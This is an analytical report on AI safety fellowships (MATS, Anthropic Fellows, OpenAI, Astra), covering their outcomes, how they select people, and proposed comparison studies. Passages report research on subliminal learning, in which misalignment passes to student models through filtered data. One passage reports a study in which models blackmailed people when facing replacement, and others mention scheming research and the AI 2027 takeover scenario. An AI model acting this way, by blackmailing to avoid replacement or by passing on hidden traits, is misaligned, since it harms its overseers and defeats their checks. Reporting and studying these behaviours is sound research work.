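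Extension fellows published more often in all four cohorts that allow the comparison. They had several more months of funded research but had also passed another round of selection, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the extra months. The extension also became less selective over time. Extension fellows make up 44% of the Summer 2024 fellows in the table and 78% of those from Summer 2025, which may explain part of the fall from 94% to 63%.

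Much of the remaining difference comes from how long each cohort has had to publish. MATS estimates that the ninth cohort had had about six months and the sixth about two years, so the figure of 12 out of 87 (13 in another table of the same analysis) mostly reflects how recently those fellows started. A fair comparison would check every cohort at the same point, say 18 months after the main program.

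The tracker may also be incomplete. MATS accepted 36 fellows into the 5.1 extension, but only 25 appear in that row. Some of the other 11 may have joined a later cohort and be listed there instead, but the rest would be missing.

Citations vary even more with cohort age. Fellows in the 6.1 row average 38 citations, and those in the 8.1 row about 8. A few highly cited papers can account for most of such an average. The median fellow in 6.1 had three publications.

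### Jobs, and what alumni credit

MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 fellows in the 5.1 extension about five months after it ended. MATS reports that 61% of the 18 were working full time on AI safety, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing PhDs, and 17% (three people) were unemployed. Most fellows had hoped to join a frontier laboratory (a company building the most advanced AI systems), but MATS found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join one and did.

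This may be better for research directions than it was for the fellows, because independent researchers and PhD students can often continue with their own ideas, whereas a new employee usually works on the employer's agenda. But independent research depends on grants, and several fellows worried about its stability.

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS surveyed alumni again and received 123 responses. Asked how MATS had affected their outcomes, 32 credited increased research or technical skill, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. The respondents were volunteers, and probably more successful and engaged than the average alum. As one would expect of a training program, all five answers concern the person's abilities or prospects rather than the quality of the research idea.

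Many alumni have also attended more than one program. Christopher Clay assembled a dataset of 647 current participants and alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, calls it the largest alumni dataset in the field. Clay found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Among those from MATS, 33 had done another fellowship before it and 15 did one afterwards. If each program counts the same person's job or startup as its own success, adding up the programs' results will overstate what they achieved together.

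Clay also estimated that around 30 people in the dataset, about 4.5%, worked at frontier laboratories outside the safety teams. Clay made this rough estimate quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment about who counted as working in safety.

### The organizations alumni founded

Six organizations appear on most of MATS's lists of those its fellows founded: Apollo Research, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Labs, Theorem and Workshop Labs. A new organization can easily pursue an existing idea, so each one's research direction needs to be graded for novelty.

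Timaeus and Simplex, which brought ideas from mathematics and physics into the study of neural networks, have the best claim to opening new directions. Apollo belongs in the second grade, new work inside an existing direction. Leap Labs, which began in interpretability, and Theorem, which works on proving that software behaves as intended, seem to belong there too, because both fields already had many researchers. Workshop Labs, which develops personalized AI, is harder to grade because it is mainly building a product. None of the six looks like a replication effort. The grades for the last three are tentative, since MATS's lists contain little more than their names.

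MATS has recently started to select explicitly for new directions. Its residency, whose next intake begins in early 2027, has an "Incubation" track for people founding new research agendas or organizations, and MATS tells applicants that the track is not for extending an existing agenda. Residents get 6 to 24 months, and the track requires evidence of research ability, so it would test an idea for longer and with more experienced people than the fellowship does.

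### Apollo Research

Apollo's founder, Marius Hobbhahn, was studying for a PhD in machine learning when he joined the Winter 2022–23 cohort, which had 58 fellows and 17 mentors. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic. Hobbhahn says his topic was deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal. He also published several posts on interpretability. He announced Apollo on May 30, 2023.

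Hobbhahn says in MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that it's hard to find people with similar agendas who are also enjoyable to work with. At MATS, future co-founders could get to know each other and watch each other's research progress without committing to anything.

Hobbhahn's account is specific and believable, and it fits the 2024 survey, in which 82% of alumni called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value. But he describes how a team formed, and does not say that a MATS project showed that Apollo's research direction was promising.

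Apollo started out with interpretability and evaluations, which test what AI systems can and will do. Neither field was new. The evaluator now called METR had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and interpretability was a popular subject at MATS. According to Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn*, Apollo now tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind before deployment and studies scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also sells software for monitoring coding agents.

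In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) argued that a new organization does not need to be novel. He was responding to critics who thought the field needed great agendas more than it needed organizations. He thought a new group could spend its first year or so replicating other people's work, extending existing agendas or taking on projects that other organizations wanted to outsource, and that its own ideas would follow. He suggested that two to five people work together for six months before committing, and considered MATS a great place to try this. He admitted he was biased, since he had just founded an organization himself.

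He also proposed that funders offer new groups $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a year. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so MATS is a fairly cheap way to find out whether potential founders work well together.

It's less clear what would have happened to Hobbhahn without MATS. He had already published safety research, and in July 2022 he had received a $30,103 grant for nine months of independent work. The grant's public record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, also lists the founding of Apollo among the grant's outcomes. Apollo may well have needed both the grant and MATS, in which case each deserves part of the credit. Without MATS, Hobbhahn would probably have continued in AI safety, but he might not have met the same co-founders.

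### Why these outcomes don't measure novelty or counterfactual effect

A paper that opens a new direction adds as much to a publication count as the tenth paper on a familiar one. Citations are a worse measure, because papers in crowded fields can collect more of them. A modest improvement on a subject that 500 people study may quickly attract 50 citations, but a strong paper in a field of five people can't. Job figures don't include research topics, so a fellow who joins a safety team to pursue an idea from MATS counts the same as one who joins after giving up on theirs.

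Researchers could measure novelty fairly directly by grading each of MATS's 215 or so publications against the work that existed when its project began. At two hours per paper, this would take about 430 hours, a small expense for a program of MATS's size. The graders would disagree about some papers, and they would not see projects that led to no publication.

Counterfactual effect is harder to measure. Thomas-Walters, who specializes in evaluation and is new to AI safety, checked 17 training programs and found that none had published any comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. She considered MATS one of the most transparent, but noted that 30% of alumni in its 2024 survey said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that motivated may well have gone into alignment research without the program.

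MATS's publication analysis supports the same conclusion. For the two most recent cohorts, the strongest single predictor of whether fellows published was the score reviewers had given their publication record when they applied. Part of MATS's apparent success therefore comes from choosing people who already publish.

Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers faster, and doesn't expect every hire to be someone the field would otherwise have lost. This is reasonable, and getting people there faster can be valuable. But testing whether MATS does so takes a comparison group too, because it depends on what would have happened without MATS.

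### A comparison at the cutoff

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants just above a program's cutoff with applicants just below it (a regression discontinuity design). Because selection is imprecise, the two groups should be almost equally capable, and a clear difference in their later careers would be good evidence of the program's effect. She proposes checking who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a secondary measure. Researchers could find much of this on public profiles without surveying anyone.

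With a strict cutoff, the effect of the program is the difference in outcomes between people just above and just below it. If the cutoff only changes an applicant's chance of getting in, the formula becomes:

Effect = jump in outcome at the cutoff / jump in the chance of attending at the cutoff

Suppose 52% of people just above a cutoff later work in AI safety, compared with 50% just below it, and crossing the cutoff raises the chance of attending by 10 percentage points. The estimated effect of attending is 2/10, or 20 percentage points.

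MATS's Summer 2026 selection is an awkward fit for this method. The composite score decided which Empirical applicants reached the mentors, apart from those who came in by special routes, but most people who reached the mentors still didn't get a place. If clearing the cutoff raised the chance of attending by 5 percentage points, and attending raised the chance of a safety career by 20, the difference at the cutoff would be only 1 point. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

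People needed in each group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the typical rate of the outcome and d is the difference to detect. If p is 50% and d is 1 percentage point, the study would need about 40,000 people in each group. Only about 2,200 people applied to the whole program.

The mentors' stage has no sharp score cutoff either. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 Empirical applicants who reached the mentors into tenths by score. Streams ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 2% of the fourth, 28% of the fifth and 38% of the highest.

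The mentors' own rankings would work better. Researchers could compare the last people who received offers from each stream with the first people on its waiting list. The mentors had judged both groups good enough to work with, and an offer greatly increased the chance of attending. Detecting a 20-point effect would take about 100 people in each group, and a 10-point effect about 400. MATS put around 63 applicants on waiting lists in Summer 2026, so detecting even the larger effect would require at least two cohorts. Anyone later admitted from the waiting list should stay in the waiting-list group, since moving them would bias the comparison.

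MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that 569 of the Summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. Some rejected applicants in the comparison group would likewise reapply and attend MATS later, and others would attend Astra or Pivotal. The study would therefore measure the effect of getting into MATS now instead of later or somewhere else. That would understate the overall effect of fellowships, but it may be what a funder deciding whether to expand MATS wants to know.

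A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training program, objected that the top three people in a class of fifteen often matter more than the other twelve combined, and that the cutoff comparison leaves them out. When another commenter raised a similar point, Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both claims are plausible, but the comparison can't show which matters more because it only measures the effect on borderline applicants.

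Kidd mainly objected to a different design, in which MATS would choose fellows by lottery from its best applicants. He argued that mentors are volunteers who want to pick the strongest people, and that results could take 6 to 18 months to appear. A study of past applicants avoids the first problem and much of the second. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had not published the results, and that MATS was preparing its own updated analysis.

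Even a perfect comparison of fellows would measure MATS's effect on careers, not on research directions. If a mentor had turned one fellow away, they would probably have taken the next person on the list and run much the same project. Researchers would have to compare mentors to learn whether MATS advances directions that would otherwise stall.

The Winter 2024–25 selection offers a rough way to test whether research directions depended on MATS. Staff accepted some prospective mentors with middling ratings and rejected others. Someone with access to their applications could check how many of each group's proposed projects have since gone ahead, with or without MATS. The two groups would be small, and they would differ somewhat because staff chose partly for diversity. But if most of the rejected mentors' projects went ahead anyway, it would be hard to argue that those directions had depended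 on MATS.

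## The Anthropic Fellows Program: research questions set by a laboratory

At MATS, dozens of mentors from different organizations decide which ideas to try. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, one company sets the research priorities, supplies most of the mentors and later hires many of the fellows. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) dates the program's launch to December 2024.

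### How Anthropic chooses projects

Fellows help shape the details of their projects, but they choose from a list that Anthropic writes. Each project must address an empirical question that fits the company's overall research priorities, and it should lead to something public, such as a paper. These requirements leave little room for theories that need long preparation.

The program has changed a good deal since Anthropic announced it as a pilot:

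| | Launch terms | Latest terms |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10–15 fellows | More than 200 fellows so far, across all cohorts |
| Length | 6 months | 4 months |
| Expected result | A first-authored or co-first-authored paper from every fellow | Public output, such as a paper |
| Safety subjects | Adversarial robustness, dangerous-capability evaluations and scalable oversight, among others | Scalable oversight, adversarial robustness and control, model organisms, mechanistic interpretability, AI security, model welfare |
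| Tracks | AI safety | AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, economics and policy |

Model organisms are AI systems to which researchers deliberately add a flaw so they can study it. Model welfare is the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

Security is the only clear addition to the program's safety subjects, since Anthropic's sample projects at launch already covered model organisms, interpretability and welfare. The tracks that USC Viterbi (2026) listed for the cohort starting in January 2027 are a bigger change. They include reinforcement learning and systems performance, which are central to building more capable models, so parts of the program may now serve Anthropic's general technical needs as much as its safety research.

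### Papers and jobs

Anthropic reported in its posting for the May and July 2026 cohorts that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time offer. Rumage attributes the 80% to the first cohort alone. If that cohort had 10 to 15 members, as planned, one fellow's outcome would change either figure by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The latest figures are lower. Over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those from past cohorts joined Anthropic full time. The program hasn't necessarily become less productive. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, as in MATS's newer cohorts, and producing a paper is not quite the same as publishing one. The job figures aren't comparable either, because some people decline offers.

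Anthropic does not say how many fellows each percentage covers. If the 65% applies to about 200 people, up to 70 have published nothing from their fellowship.

### Subliminal learning

One of the program's best-known papers is *Subliminal Learning*, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues released in July 2025 and *Nature* published in April 2026. If even this paper did not open a new research direction, the typical fellowship project probably didn't either.

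The paper concerns distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They often do this to make a cheaper version of the teacher. Cloud and colleagues wanted to know whether the student also picks up traits that have nothing to do with the material it studies. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a language model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This is the teacher.
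2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and discard any answer that breaks the format or might refer to the trait.
3. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers that remain.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal.

The student named the teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favorite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. The teacher and student were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

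A preference for owls is harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with teachers that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, yet students still became more likely to give harmful answers. Brodsky writes in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that students also picked up misalignment from a misaligned teacher's step-by-step solutions to math problems. This matters to developers who train new models on older models' output and rely on filters to remove harmful content.

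In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not pick out the ones associated with a trait better than chance. That makes a hidden verbal clue unlikely, though the model could have missed one.

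A test without any language provides better evidence. The team trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits and gave it extra outputs that had no role in the task. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) calls these "ghost outputs". Training changed them only because they shared the network's inner layers with the digit outputs. A student network with the same starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then learned to copy the ghost outputs on random noise. The student learned to classify digits even though it never saw a digit, a label or the first network's digit scores.

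### Why the starting point matters

In the original experiments, traits passed mainly between copies of the same model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano transmitted a preference to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and learning a trait moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For some unrelated input, let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent, the standard training method, to shrink the squared difference, its weights move by:

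Student's step = η × JᵀJΔ

Here η is the learning rate, a small positive number. The dot product of this step with Δ measures how far the student has followed the teacher:

Δ · (student's step) = η × |JΔ|²

A square is never negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, sideways, whatever the input was about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step, the student also gets slightly better at the trait with its step, or at least no worse.

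For example, suppose a network has two weights, with Δ = (3, −1) and J = (1, 2). The teacher's output rises by 3 − 2 = 1, and the student moves along (1, 2) to copy it. The student's second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's step with Δ is 3 − 2 = 1, so on balance the student moves in the teacher's direction. Now suppose the teacher had started from different weights, with J = (1, 4), and the two models' outputs happened to match at first. The same Δ would lower the teacher's output by 1. The student, whose J is still (1, 2), would move along (−1, −2) to copy it. The dot product would be −1, so on balance the student would move in the opposite direction to the teacher.

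The theorem assumes tiny training steps and a student that copies the teacher's outputs directly, whereas the language models trained for many steps on a filtered sample of numbers. It sets no minimum size for the effect. It shows why a shared starting point helps, but it doesn't rule out transfer between models that started differently.

### Who had the idea, and was it new?

Anthropic does not say who proposed the project. Sam Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who works elsewhere, supervised it jointly. Evans and two co-authors, Jan Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley, had already worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in many other situations. Subliminal learning is a natural next question for people who study unexpected effects of training. This background and Anthropic's practice of having mentors pitch projects suggest that the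 idea came from the mentors' side. But Cloud had a PhD in statistics and an interest in distillation, so he could easily have contributed to it.

Distillation was an old technique. Researchers had known for about a decade that a teacher model's outputs carry more information than its final answers, and some called this extra information "dark knowledge". When the project began, a well-informed researcher would probably have classed it as new work within an existing direction. The result was surprising enough to open a narrower direction, which at least three groups were pursuing in 2026.

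It's less clear that the idea needed this fellowship. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and the best-known experiments ran on a competitor's models. A funded outside group could have done the same work, and Evans's collaborators were well placed to. The program paid for the fellows' time and brought them together with both supervisors, which may have produced the result sooner.

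Both lead authors then got jobs at Anthropic. *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le* follows Le's path from independent researcher to fellow to employee. MATS's *Alex Cloud* describes Cloud as an Anthropic researcher interested in localizing what models learn and in using distillation to make them forget things. These hires show that Anthropic valued the researchers, but the follow-up papers are better evidence that other people thought the idea was worth more work.

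### What the follow-up work found

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the effect to a single steering vector, which shifts a model's behavior when added to its internal activity. The researchers measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" changed the teacher's activity on average. Students barely acquired the preference when the researchers removed this change while the teacher wrote its numbers, but they did acquire it when the researchers added the change without giving the instruction. Training had pushed the students' activity in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed over half of the effect.

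This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when added directly to the model, the more of the preference students tended to pick up. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect on the model's preferences, and students did not learn to like those animals.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) were more skeptical in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves computing resources by freezing a model's weights and learning a small correction to them. A setting called rank controls how flexible that correction is. In Qwen2.5, the preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64, and both disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

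The effect also depended on the instructions given to the model. One set of students, trained and tested with Qwen's default instructions, mentioned wolves in 50% of answers, up from 9% before training. When the team tested the same students without those instructions, the figure was 13%. A developer might therefore miss a hidden trait by testing a model under different instructions from those used in training.

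Nief and colleagues could not check whether GPT-4.1 behaved the same way, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights, or when they used plain gradient descent instead of methods that adjust the step size for each weight. The lack of transfer under plain gradient descent is a problem for the theorem, which is about that method.

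In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got different results, which show that subliminal learning isn't always a product of LoRA. They transmitted preferences while training every weight with plain gradient descent, although this required a much higher learning rate. Their detailed experiments used Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards with no chat training, so Nief and colleagues may still be right about larger chat models.

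Tang and colleagues also tested whether teacher and student need the same origin. Pythia comes in versions with different starting weights and versions that saw their training data in a different order. For each combination, the team trained thousands of students on numbers and counted those with a stronger preference than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
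|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

When both differed, 5,010 students beat every control, far more than the roughly 600 that chance could plausibly produce. But the effect was usually tiny, and the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the students' language skills.

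Transfer was more consistent when the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Part of the signal was probably direct, since the student was trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names. When the team hid those names, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

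Cloud had told Brodsky that developers need to worry in only a limited number of settings, because the effect requires a shared base model. A shared base model still makes a large difference, but developers can no longer safely assume that different models are immune. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) addresses whether developers can detect a hidden trait before training on the data, which may be the most useful question for them.

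Two of these follow-ups came out of other mentored programs, where newcomers tested how far the original fellowship's result held. MATS supported the work by Blank and colleagues, whose last author is Neel Nanda. The fellows' supervisor, apparently Nanda, used the funding website Manifund to pay two of them for two months each when the main program was not funding them. He acknowledged the conflict of interest but thought that basic research on puzzling model behavior was worth paying for. Tang and Anand worked in a summer program run by EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group.

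### For and against laboratory direction

Fellows at a laboratory work closely with people who know which problems its models have, and the laboratory can put a good result to use more directly than all but a few outside programs could. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) after seeing only a handful of attacks. Anthropic says this became a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to models above a certain level of risk. Adopting the method is stronger evidence than a job offer would be that the laboratory based a decision on the project's results.

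Anthropic also publishes results that are uncomfortable for AI companies, which suggests that it doesn't want only reassuring research. In another project, fellows let 16 leading models send emails and read sensitive information in simulated companies. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals.

The program won't offer a project that doesn't fit Anthropic's priorities, however good the applicant. Having many mentors does less to correct this than it would at MATS, because most of them work for Anthropic. These mentors may disagree about methods, but they have all chosen to do safety research inside a company that builds frontier models. An applicant who doubts that this approach can work at all would have trouble finding a supervisor. Outside mentors such as Evans help, but they too supervise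 work within Anthropic's priorities.

People also disagree about how well the company's priorities match those of safety research. After an early round, one critic argued that two of the program's papers were not mainly about safety. One introduced a way to train models on tasks without labeled answers, which could help developers build more capable systems. A defender replied that research often ends up somewhere other than planned, and that this is fine for a minority of projects. That is reasonable for exploratory work, but a company that sells AI models has less reason than a nonprofit to notice when such projects become common.

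Hiring makes the results harder to interpret. More than a third of past fellows have joined Anthropic, so an ambitious fellow has good reason to choose a project that will impress the staff within four months. Such a fellow may prefer a safe idea that produces a paper to a risky one that fails for interesting reasons. Anthropic can also end a line of work without judging it a failure, by hiring the person who did it and assigning them to something else.

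### The OpenAI Safety Fellowship

OpenAI's pilot follows a similar model but covers somewhat different subjects. Its stated priorities included safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. OpenAI also invited applications from social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction, who might raise questions that machine-learning researchers would miss.

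The announcement describes the research as independent but doesn't specify whether mentors or fellows propose projects. Fellows may work remotely or at Constellation. They receive credits for OpenAI's public API but no access to its internal systems, so they can't easily study questions that depend on unreleased models or private training data.

Each fellow should produce a substantial piece of research, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, by the end of the program. OpenAI had reported no results by early December 2026, less than three months after the program began.

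## The Astra Fellowship and the AI 2027 scenario

Constellation's Astra Fellowship, unlike the laboratories' programs, draws its mentors from many organizations and openly looks for people who want to start something. Two members of its first cohort, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, began work there on what became AI 2027, a fictional account of how AI might overtake humans within a few years.

### Three cohorts

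Constellation planned a first cohort of around 20 people, who would work with experienced advisors from January 8 to April 1, 2024. AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, offered accepted applicants $15,000 each for ten weeks of research. Constellation provided housing and meals and let advisors decide how to work with their fellows.

The next call for applications came in September 2025, when USC Viterbi (2025) circulated an invitation to spend three to six months at Constellation. The second cohort started in January 2026, two years after the first, so researchers pursuing a direction that looked promising in spring 2024 had no new Astra fellows to recruit for almost two years. The third cohort runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and has two streams, one for empirical research and one for strategy and governance.

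### Mentors and "unscoped" problems

Applicants to the empirical stream go through an initial screening, a coding test, work tests and an interview. Constellation pairs successful applicants with mentors, who help them choose a project. It lists eleven empirical mentors, including five from Redwood Research and two from Truthful AI, Owain Evans and Jan Betley, who worked on subliminal learning. Most empirical fellows probably join research agendas that are already well under way.

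The strategy and governance stream has 34 listed mentors, 13 of whom work at Coefficient Giving. A mentor at a grantmaker may be able to help a good project get funding afterwards, which would make it easier to act on its results. But a fellow who hopes for a grant has a reason to choose ideas the grantmaker already likes.

For its *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*, Constellation seeks people who can work on "difficult and unscoped problems", such as concentration of power, AI verification (checking that developers or countries keep their commitments) and governance after AI can do most human work. People can agree that these problems are serious without knowing what a researcher should do about them. A fellow working on concentration of power must first decide which threat to study and what would count as progress, whereas one testing a defense against jailbreaks already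 has a model, a method and a score to improve.

This comes close to asking for new research directions, but most strategy fellows still work on their mentor's priorities. Constellation expects only a few to take the independent route and sets a high bar for them. It also welcomes mentors who are themselves exploring new directions, so new ideas can come from mentors as well as fellows. Outsiders may find it harder to get in because Constellation wants two references and encourages applicants to include one from its own network.

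### What Constellation has published about results

Constellation reports that over 80% of the first cohort now work full time in AI safety, at organizations including Redwood, METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It has not published how many people took part. If 20 did, as planned, at least 17 have such jobs, and each person accounts for 5 percentage points of the reported share.

In a post advertising the third cohort, bruce worded the claim differently, writing that 80% "landed" full-time roles after Astra, which would include people who have since left. Neither version shows how many would have worked in AI safety without the fellowship. Lifland, for example, had already done research on AI robustness.

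No comparable job figure exists for the second cohort, and Constellation has not published the cohort's size or a full list of its projects. Constellation names two pieces of empirical research by earlier fellows, both in existing directions. One is about getting models to show their full capabilities, and the other is an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model. A better candidate for a new direction is a research agenda on AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, written by Joe Kwon, a fellow in the second cohort. Constellation reports that feedback at Astra helped him write it. The agenda is only a plan, and its value as a direction depends on whether other researchers take it up.

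### Scenario writing before Astra

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked with Lifland and Dean at Astra, had been writing AI scenarios for years. He published one in August 2021 that correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. He later joined OpenAI's governance team, where he wrote detailed internal reports on how the race to build human-level AI might unfold, as The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) recounts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the new scenario as the promised sequel to the 2021 one.

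Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Dean was a Harvard student who knew a lot about AI hardware. So the scenario began with an experienced author, a well-known forecaster and one person who fits the usual picture of a fellow.

Accounts differ on when Kokotajlo and Lifland began working together. The Star dates their partnership to after Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. In the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026), Lifland says he wrote the first version in early 2024, with Kokotajlo "helping a bit". Lifland's account is firsthand and fits Astra's dates, so the earlier start is more likely.

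### How the team built the scenario

AI 2027 follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems learn to do its programming and then its research. Each generation helps build the next, and within about a year the systems far exceed the best humans at every cognitive task. China steals one of the models, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. When OpenBrain's staff see signs that their AI is working against them, a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending the company keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other it slows down for a few months and manages, with some luck, to align its systems.

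The authors wrote the story one period at a time, working out what would follow from the events so far. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

Supplementary forecasts covered computing power, security, AI goals, the arrival of automated coding and the speed of progress after that. Lifland told AXRP that the team put its early computing forecasts straight into the scenario, but finished its timeline forecasts later and used them mainly to explain its reasoning. Moving the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken too much work.

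The original forecast of dates relied heavily on METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes half the time. The authors extrapolated this upward and estimated how long a horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. Much depends on whether each doubling of the horizon takes as long as the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes six months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of its predecessor. (These numbers are invented, and the team's model tracks training inputs instead of months.) The total time for infinitely many doublings is:

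6 + 6r + 6r² + … = 6 / (1 − r) months

If r is 0.8, the horizon becomes infinite after 30 months. If r is 0.9, it takes 60 months, and if r is 1, it never happens. A small change in r, which past data barely constrain, can therefore move the forecast by years. In the original model, Lifland gave 45% weight each to steady and accelerating growth, and 10% to slowing growth. He now considers the difficulty of choosing the growth curve one of the method's two biggest limitations.

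Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level story. Thomas Larsen, the former MATS fellow, joined full time around mid-2024. Dean worked part time and produced the computing and security forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team published AI 2027 in April 2025, a year after Astra's first cohort ended.

### Later work and revised forecasts

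The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, later built a new forecasting model and released it in December 2025. It also lists among its work *AI 2040: Plan A* (published in July 2026), proposals for regulating American AI developers, and Kokotajlo's Senate testimony in September. AI 2027 was meant as a prediction, but before the next scenario was released, Lifland described it as partly a recommendation of what governments should do.

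The forecasts first moved later and then earlier. In the table, an "automated coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top experts at almost every cognitive task.

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: median 2028 | AGI: median around 2031 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder: 2029; AGI: 2030 | Automated coder: 2032; AGI: 2035 |
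| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, or 75% when averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. By August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70–90%. It also listed some predictions that had not come true, including that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects.

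The August update reduced the team's dependence on time horizons. One new method uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The wait is then:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That gives a date around May 2028. Outsiders can dispute each of the three numbers separately, which makes the forecast easier to criticize than a date given without them.

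Three months later the forecasts moved sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times, which put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule. Even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All the authors now think AI will probably reach the point in 2027 where a company would choose it over the best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%.

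The original story may therefore have been closer to the truth about AI-driven acceleration than the more elaborate model that followed it. Nobody could have known this in spring 2024, because testing the predictions required more than a year of events. At the end of Astra, people could judge at most whether the draft was plausible and whether its authors worked well together.

### A new direction or a new team?

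Kokotajlo had the idea before Astra. The fellows shaped it a great deal, and Lifland wrote the first draft, but they were developing an approach their mentor had used since 2021.

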